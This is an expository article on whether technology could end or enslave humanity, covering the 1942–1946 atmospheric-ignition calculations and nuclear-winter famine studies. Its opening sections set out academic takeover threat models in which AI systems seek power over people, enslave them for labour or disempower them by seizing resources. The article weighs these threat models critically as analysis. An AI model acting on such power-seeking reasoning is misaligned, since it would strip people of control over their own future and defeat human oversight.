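# Human extinction through technology, and whether machines could enslave humanity

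## What extinction, takeover and enslavement mean

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have asked whether technology could cause it. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). A related fear, familiar from fiction, is that machines might rule or enslave people.

Extinction, takeover and enslavement are different outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. A disaster that kills a billion people is not extinction, because about seven billion remain alive. A machine that nobody can overrule has taken over, but it may not enslave anyone, because it may have no use for human labour. In public debate, people often treat proof of one outcome as proof of another, so the terms need to be defined first.

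### Six outcomes

The influenza of 1918 and the two world wars were cases of mass death with survivors, in which tens of millions of people died but humanity carried on. In a collapse, a society loses its institutions, industry and technical capacity for a long time, but many of its people live. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, whose civilisations fell to European ships and weapons but whose descendants are alive today. His examples of extinction are the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. The better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably hastened the disappearance of these archaic humans.

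Human extinction would take far more than the collapse of civilization, because people live in almost every environment on Earth and some of them depend very little on industry. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, argues that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone everywhere, leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to understand and resist it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that global disruption need not lead to collapse, or collapse to extinction. Writers in this field also use a wider term, existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

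The other three outcomes concern control, and people may survive all of them. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. For instance, systems that run armies and markets might use that position to seize political control. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to control their own future, suddenly or gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems perform better. Each handover makes sense at the time, but eventually nobody can realistically take the decisions back. Enslavement is narrower and means holding people under control and forcing them to work for ends that are not theirs, as planters did on the sugar estates of the Caribbean. An AI that forced people to build and repair its power stations would be enslaving them.

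Each of these last three can happen without the others. The gradual handover disempowers people even though no machine has seized power. Enslavement does not require an AI takeover, since humans have enslaved other humans without one. Nor does it imply that humanity as a whole has lost control, since some people were enslaved while others went on running their states. Conversely, a population could lose all say over its future without ever being forced to work. If machines did the work better than people, even an AI that had taken over by conquest would have no reason to keep slaves.

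Takeover and disempowerment come closest to implying one another. Adam Bales's *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) includes disempowerment in its definition of takeover, but also describes a case in which AI systems arguably take over without disempowering humans. The systems run a civilisation across the Milky Way, while humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, perhaps because they have weapons that deter an attack. Bales counts this as a loss because people have no say in nearly everything that happens, but he grants that others would deny that it disempowers them at all.

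### When power for machines means less power for people

Most writers on takeover try to show that AI systems could acquire great power. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that they will and asks what would follow for humans. His answer depends on a distinction between two meanings of the word "power".

Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and money, computers and energy all provide it. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. It need not harm them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, and the team benefits. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate, a term already used in political philosophy.

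The distinction between power-to and domination matters because a quick argument for human disempowerment uses "power" in both senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The first premise is about power-to, since it rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for very different final goals. The second premise is true of domination, which always involves someone being dominated, but false of power-to. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. Bales concludes that the quick argument is invalid, and then looks for better ones.

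One of them involves power-over. An AI system might seek control of people for their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. For that it must be strong enough to overpower humanity but weak enough to need human work or be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. If AI abilities grow fairly continuously, some systems will pass through it. But perhaps any system that could subdue humanity could also do without it, in which case the zone is empty. Enslavement for labour depends on this point more than any other outcome does, because a machine that gains nothing from human work has no reason to force people to do it.

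Enslaving people would also have to benefit an AI more than trading with them. Nations often buy the products of one another's labour rather than take them by force, because war is destructive and uncertain even for the stronger side. People under attack would retaliate with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and if several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some against others. An AI that hired its workers would have some power over them, but hardly the kind that "enslavement" describes.

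According to the other argument, AI systems could disempower humans by taking resources, or by remaking the world in ways that leave it less fit for human life. This requires neither the Goldilocks zone nor any interest in people. It depends mainly on the scope of the systems' goals. A trading system that aims only to advise on one share in the next minute needs few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, could always use more. Bales thinks AI systems with such unbounded goals might deprive people of what they need for decent lives (he calls this incapacitation) or of any influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement).

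Bales ends with ten claims that support the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broad, humans will lack the control to make those goals safe for people, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three are about strength: the systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, will outnumber them, and will receive substantial power from them voluntarily. The remaining three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force has an advantage over cooperation, and that machines tend to gain resources at human expense. Disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and would not be certain even if they were. Bales finds the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and regards the matter as unsettled. That seems fair, since the premises are mostly predictions, though people can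 observe whether some of them come true, such as how much power humans hand over.

### Why technology and not asteroids

Asteroids and supervolcanoes might also end the species, but this report focuses on technology because humanity's long survival limits how dangerous natural hazards can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated that limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If extinction has a constant rate μ per year, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too.

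Over a century, these upper limits come to about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870, and the real figure may be far smaller. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

Survivorship bias could distort this estimate, because only a species that survived can make it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this by treating the arrival of beings able to study their own past as a chance event. Even if that event takes extremely long on average, the strict ceiling rises by only about a fifth. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would have a short past, whereas humans have a long one. This reasoning fails if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. The three researchers find that implausible,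 partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

No comparable record exists for new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. By the same formula, a risk of about 1 in 35 a year would leave a one in ten chance of surviving those 81 years. That ceiling is so high that it offers almost no reassurance. The record is even shorter for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps.

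A weak ceiling is not evidence that the danger is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this part is much more speculative. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two, and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species. This gives a risk of extinction for 1962 more than four times their strictest ceiling on natural risk. Because the one in a thousand is assumed, the calculation mainly illustrates how small a man-made risk would have to be to stay under the natural limit.

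### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than care.

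His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. In the alternative history, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. A ban on physics research would only have delayed the leak of the secret, and trying to confiscate all the glass would have been hopeless. Before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody could have known whether such a bomb would be hard or easy to make.

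The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing harm, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza, but it is still far from extinction. An argument about extinction therefore needs a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom mentions but does not pursue. He argues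 that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

One objection is that the balls affect each other. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a cheap enough vaccine neutralises an engineered virus, so a society that draws balls slowly may live with the danger for longer before it has the remedy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model to make a related case. They find that faster development may raise the risk in the short run yet lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level of technology and because richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. To illustrate the first effect with invented numbers, if one stage of technology carries a 1 in 1,000 risk each year and the next is safe, a world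 that stays at the first stage for a thousand years faces a total risk of about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a world that leaves after a century. Moving faster no longer helps in this way if the next stage is more dangerous.

The best reply seems to come from a commenter on the essay, who argued that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. A pathogen has to be released only once, but a vaccine may have to reach people everywhere. The objection therefore weakens the idea that halting invention would be safe, but it doesn't settle whether the urn holds a black ball.

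### Four questions for any case

The urn metaphor doesn't identify which technologies are dangerous, so each has to be examined separately. A useful rule from Sienicki and Sienicki is that every step toward extinction needs its own argument, and evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. Four questions apply that rule to any technology, from an atomic bomb to an AI agent.

- By what mechanism would the technology kill everyone, or bring everyone under control? "It would be very powerful" does not answer this.
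- What are the quantities? A process that needs more energy or material than exists, or more time than people would need to stop it, fails here however frightening it sounds.
- What is the evidence, and of what kind? A measurement, a simulation and a chain of reasoning about machines that do not yet exist deserve different degrees of trust.
- What would count against the claim? The ceiling on natural extinction has a clear answer: a natural hazard known to kill off whole species like ours more often than about once in 14,000 years would refute it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars, and found none that was both deadly enough and frequent enough.

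## Whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen began to fuse, and that the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes this as apparently the first such catastrophe that scientists seriously considered.

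Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, dismissed out of hand the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, according to Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the laboratory, was more concerned. He took a train from California to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on the scattering of radiation, and they went to a lake house in Michigan (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Compton later recalled that they wanted more experiments before ruling ignition out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe could show that ignition was very improbable but could not prove it impossible.

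### What a spreading reaction needs

Atomic nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome this repulsion, which requires an extremely high temperature. The most energetic result is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. That is several million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two molecules.

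For the reaction to spread, these fragments must heat the neighbouring nitrogen enough to make it fuse too. But hot air loses energy quickly. Its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes because the surrounding air is transparent to it. The air also cools as it expands. The atmosphere could therefore ignite only if there were a temperature at which fusion produced energy faster than the air lost it, and a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature.

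Many scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why the Sun can sustain fusion if air and water cannot. Bethe (1946) answered that the Sun is so large, and its temperature changes so gradually from centre to surface, that radiation takes a very long time to escape. A bomb heats only a small volume, and radiation carries the energy into the cold surroundings almost at once.

### The 1946 report

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They wrote it in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, the first atomic test, so the decision to go ahead with the test must have rested on earlier work.

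Where the three did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. In one version of the calculation, this held even for slow nuclei, which electrical repulsion would normally keep apart. A second version accounted for the repulsion with a formula by the physicist George Gamow, which made fusion much rarer at low temperatures.

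They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it was above 1 at every temperature but fell quickly as the air got hotter, to "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature", as Wiescher quotes them. They called this fall disquieting.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, especially for a calculation with no measurements of the main reaction. But a temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. Bethe estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reaches only about one million degrees, partly because the bomb also heats its own casing and other inert parts. The dangerous temperature is about 100,000 times higher than the one a bomb produces.

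The volume of air a bomb would have to heat is another obstacle. The fragments from a fusion travel some distance before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a small hot region without heating it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. To heat it to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every nucleus in about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, whereas real bombs contain kilograms. In a much larger hot region, X-rays would collide with hot electrons and take energy from them on the way out, so the air would lose energy even faster.

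The safety margin is far larger at lower temperatures. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees, then the estimate for the centre of the Sun, even the most likely reactions of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen fall short of replacing the lost energy by a factor of at least 10²⁶. At one million degrees they fall much further short. The figure of 1.6 is for air hotter than any bomb could make it, and it rests on assumptions that exaggerate the danger, so it does not mean that the world came within a factor of two of destruction.

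Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But as Kent notes, they left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through its shock and radioactive contamination.

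### Later tests of the answer

In the 1950s, Alexander Zucker and others made the missing measurements with a new accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They fired nitrogen nuclei at one another, and for security reasons nobody told them directly why the results mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. In his other paper, Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate. The two accounts don't quite match, but in both, nitrogen was no more dangerous than the report had assumed.

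Much larger bombs did not ignite the air either. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb (equal to 50 million tons of TNT) in 1961, with about 2,500 times the yield of Trinity. In an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, Teller had already argued that hydrogen bombs would not add to the danger, since they concentrate energy no more than atomic bombs do. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew.

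In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, asked more generally what a self-spreading nuclear explosion would require. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. To burn, the sea would need about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and igniting it would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 explosion.

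*Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024) puts the probability that the Trinity bomb would start a chain reaction at about 1 in 10¹⁹. It is a short exercise in a journal for undergraduates and adds little to the 1979 work.

### "Three in a million"

Popular accounts often give the wartime odds of igniting the atmosphere as three in a million. The number comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. Compton told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In Kent's account of the interview, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The magazine *Nautilus* also gives three in a million as Compton's limit, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*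 gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Either way, the number doesn't seem to come from a calculation. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or any basis for deriving one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe did not think the calculation gave even a small probability, because no bomb could plausibly create the necessary conditions.

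Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, the number is more useful as evidence of the risk Compton was willing to take. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. The war was killing far more people than that, and Compton may have had this in mind. But the people at risk had no say in the decision.

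Bethe told Horgan that before Trinity he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that his only worry was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. His public statements at the time were more cautious. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or sea. James Conant, one of the leaders of the bomb project, wrote that when the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

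### Castle Bravo and errors in the model

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and reached ships outside the calculated danger zone. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

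The usual explanation for the Castle Bravo accident is that the designers left out a reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of particle collider safety, recounts that 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The model of the explosion left out lithium-7's contribution. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. This explanation may be incomplete, since Wellerstein (2026), in *The secret causes of the Castle Bravo accident*, argues that the underlying cause has only very recently become clear.

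Bravo worries people who rely on the ignition calculation because the same laboratory, working in the same field and with lives at stake, got an important answer wrong. Ord and colleagues use it to illustrate a general problem. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

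P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would still be about one in a million if the report had called the disaster impossible.

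These inputs are invented, but serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical research, which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Physicists have made such mistakes about catastrophic risks too. A particle collider at Brookhaven in New York ran for five years under a safety argument that overlooked survivorship bias, which also affects estimates of natural extinction risk. The corrected estimate of the collider's risk was still tiny.

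This is perhaps the best defence of a number like Compton's. Three in a million could be a rough guess at the chance that the physicists had missed something fatal, although nobody could have calculated that chance from LA-602. It makes no sense as the chance that known physics allows the air to burn.

The best reply is that the mistake at Bravo was of a different kind. Bravo's designers were predicting the size of a fusion explosion in fuel they had chosen because it would burn, and they were wrong by a factor of two to four. A mistake of that size would not have ignited the atmosphere, because air at the temperatures a bomb produces is many powers of ten away from sustaining fusion. The designers wanted a realistic estimate, which could be too high or too low, whereas LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger to see whether ignition was possible even then.

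The weak point in this reply is the safety factor of 1.6, which an error as large as Bravo's would have eliminated. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no bomb can heat enough air to 10 MeV. That claim follows from how much energy a bomb releases and how much air it would have to heat, which are both simpler than the details of nitrogen fusion.

Bethe also considered whether an unknown reaction might in principle work at lower temperatures. He calculated the effect of the strongest possible resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, and still found the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He also pointed out that the main elements in air and water are abundant in stars. If they could react rapidly at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would produce much more energy than they do. Bethe treated this only as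 supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory.

Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of overlap, since a flaw in one argument matters less if an independent argument leads to the same answer. By 1979 the case against ignition rested on energy calculations, laboratory measurements, evidence from the stars and hundreds of nuclear tests. The physicists in 1945 were right, but they had much less evidence and so less reason to be sure. Bethe wrote in 1946 that any improved bomb would need its own detailed examination before a test.

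## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

Atomic bombs cannot ignite the atmosphere, but smoke from the cities they burn might kill far more people than the explosions. The explosions alone could not reach everyone. If a war used 4,400 warheads, and each killed everyone within 10 kilometres, with no overlap between them, they would cover about 1.4 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the world's land. Hundreds of millions of people live in the cities that such a war would hit, but billions live elsewhere. For them the main danger is nuclear winter, a period of cold and dim light that soot high in the atmosphere could cause.

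### From burning cities to famine

The heat from a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast wrecks others and starts more fires. Where there is plenty to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises over the whole burning area, carrying soot upwards and pulling in wind from every side.

How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow usually wash it out within weeks. The stratosphere begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, above nearly all weather, and soot can remain there for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, so it also rises further and spreads over both hemispheres.

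Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures fall within weeks, and rainfall declines. Crops ripen more slowly in the cold and the growing season gets shorter, so frost may kill them before harvest. Countries that usually export food would probably stop, and famine could spread to places that no bomb had hit.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks made the first estimates of the smoke in 1982. According to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*, they calculated that burning a million square kilometres of forest would release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. Spread over the northern hemisphere, the smoke would block 50 to 99 per cent of midday sunlight.

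A year later Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper that gave nuclear winter its name. The paper is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. They used atmospheric models to study the dust from the explosions together with the smoke from burning cities and forests. One of their main results was that about 100 megatons exploded over large cities could darken the sky for weeks, as El Cronista's *Hay 72 minutos entre la explosión de 100 megatones y el comienzo del invierno nuclear* recounts. One hundred megatons is only twice the yield of the single bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The effect on the climate therefore depends less on the bombs' total power than on how many cities burn.

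Larger studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme freezing, but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) gives a history of the debate. Interest faded when the Cold War ended. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others returned to the subject with modern climate models. They found that even a war fought with the reduced arsenals of Russia and the United States could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last ice age, or colder.

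*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon, Lee-Taylor and colleagues, 2014) models a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It estimates that the fires would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot. In the model, more than a third of the soot that reached the stratosphere was still there after 8.7 years. The soot also destroyed 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas, which would let through more of the ultraviolet light that harms people and crops.

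### How many people would starve

The best-known estimates of famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). Jehn (2026) describes their model of the food system as comprehensive in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Xia and colleagues used sunlight, temperature and rainfall from a climate model to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and used a second model to simulate ocean fishing. They then estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after a war, when its food stores would be empty.

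| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows show wars between India and Pakistan. The last shows a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on China too. All the figures use 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries the study covered.

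With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from the four crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes, the loss reaches 50 per cent. With 150 million tonnes, farmland is almost 15°C colder at the worst point, and about 90 per cent of the calories are gone in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not make up the difference, because crops supply far more food than the sea does, and the catch would shrink as well.

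The last column counts the people who would have no food if international food trade stopped completely, people ate half of the grain that now goes to livestock, and each country gave as many people as possible just enough to live on. The model also leaves out most ways in which farmers might adapt, such as planting hardier crops.

Other assumptions give very different results. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops that now feed animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Jehn, who works on food supply in disasters, cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues which found that continued trade and rapid adaptation might prevent all the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed, or grow protein from microbes in tanks. He thinks no physical limit rules this out, but notes that nobody has a clear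 plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war. Governments restricted exports during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, so it seems unwise to count on the optimistic case.

### Whether the soot would rise

Each row of the table is based on an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere. Scientists disagree most about whether the fires would put that much there.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues at Los Alamos (2018) simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan from the fireballs onwards. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometres, they found roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. When they simulated the fires too, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres and was soon removed by the weather. The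 cooling was much weaker than when they placed the soot directly, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot would do in the upper atmosphere, but disagree about how much of it the fires would send there.

Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team's simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team tested additional fuel loads and defended its wind speeds and short runs. The team granted that condensation needed more research and that its simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

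The objection about condensation has since gained support. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a column of dry smoke would reach the stratosphere only if it were at least 60°C warmer than its surroundings just above the lowest layer of air. Their simulated dry plumes reached at most half that temperature difference. A simulation without moisture will therefore tend to keep the soot too low. But moisture also makes rain, which can wash soot out as it rises, so adding moisture could change the result in either direction.

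Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) that the climate effects depend heavily on how much fuel there is to burn. In their simulations, fires that consumed 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the global climate. A hundred simultaneous fires that consumed 160 kilograms per square metre, and behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, sent soot into the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

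Real fires have not settled the matter. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it higher, as the theory predicts. But the smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. Xia and colleagues say these fires make their simulations more credible, while the Los Alamos team cites large forest fires as evidence for its conclusion.

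Ross thinks scientists' judgements tend to follow their employers. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it, although the Livermore result does not fully support either side. The split goes back to the 1980s, when Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm about igniting the atmosphere in 1942, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but said the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know. Incentives are a reason to check both sides' work. The Los Alamos study is harder to check because, according to Jehn, outsiders cannot easily get its data and code. Robock's side is also open to criticism, because many of its studies come from a small group of people and reuse the same simulations.

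*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, reviews the whole chain from explosion to famine. The committee ran no simulations of its own and did not judge which group is right. It found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the chain, in how cities burn and how people respond, and warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. It also criticised some earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their entire arsenals, when they are more likely to use about half. Its largest suggested scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the war in the last row of the table. The committee called for different teams to run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

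A 2026 University of Exeter study simulated a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. It found about 1°C of cooling across the northern hemisphere in the first year, with up to 5°C in parts of Russia, and disruption that lasted about six years (Piacente 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*). But the simulation began with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it doesn't help settle whether soot would get there. A 21-member United Nations panel is also examining the effects of nuclear war (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Its study is the first of its kind by the UN since 1988, and its report is due in 2027.

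I think the Los Alamos work is a good reason to doubt that a hundred small bombs would cause a global famine, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of thousands of larger ones.

### Who would be left

Most analysts who have considered extinction specifically doubt that a war with today's weapons would cause it, even if the soot does rise. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on catastrophic risks, agrees that extinction is very unlikely as a direct result of the war (Shulman 2020, *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*).

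The famine estimates also suggest that some people would survive. In the largest war, 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people have no food, and there is enough for the other 1.4 billion. Fewer could survive if each country divided its food equally, because most countries would then have less per person than a body needs at rest, and nearly everyone in them would starve. The model also leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn cites an estimate that losing such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent. Even if harvests fell by that much on top of the losses from the cold, the remaining food could support about 400 million people.

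Many of the survivors would probably be in the southern hemisphere. Australia does best in the simulations, because wheat would provide almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and its wheat harvest would shrink only slightly or even grow in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, and could plant crops that tolerate frost. Both would still have serious problems. Large numbers of refugees might arrive, and islands that import their fuel and medicines would run short of them. The Exeter study found that about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material would come down in the southern hemisphere, which would harm health there. But humanity would die out only if all such refuges failed, and none of these problems seems enough to cause that.

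*Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* gives estimates of between 150 and 40,000 people for the smallest population that could sustain itself. If a war and its aftermath killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, far more than any of the studies above predict, about 800,000 people would still be alive, twenty times the highest of those estimates. The world normally stores about nine months' worth of food, and if a thousandth of it remained within their reach, it would feed them for around seven years. By then the worst of the cold would be over, and they could fish and farm again.

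The survivors might not recover if they were scattered in small groups. Their total number would matter less than whether enough of them could gather in one place, with damaged land and no working industry. *How will a nuclear war end* adds that countries still able to fight might continue the war after the missiles run out and through the nuclear winter, which would make it harder to survive and rebuild.

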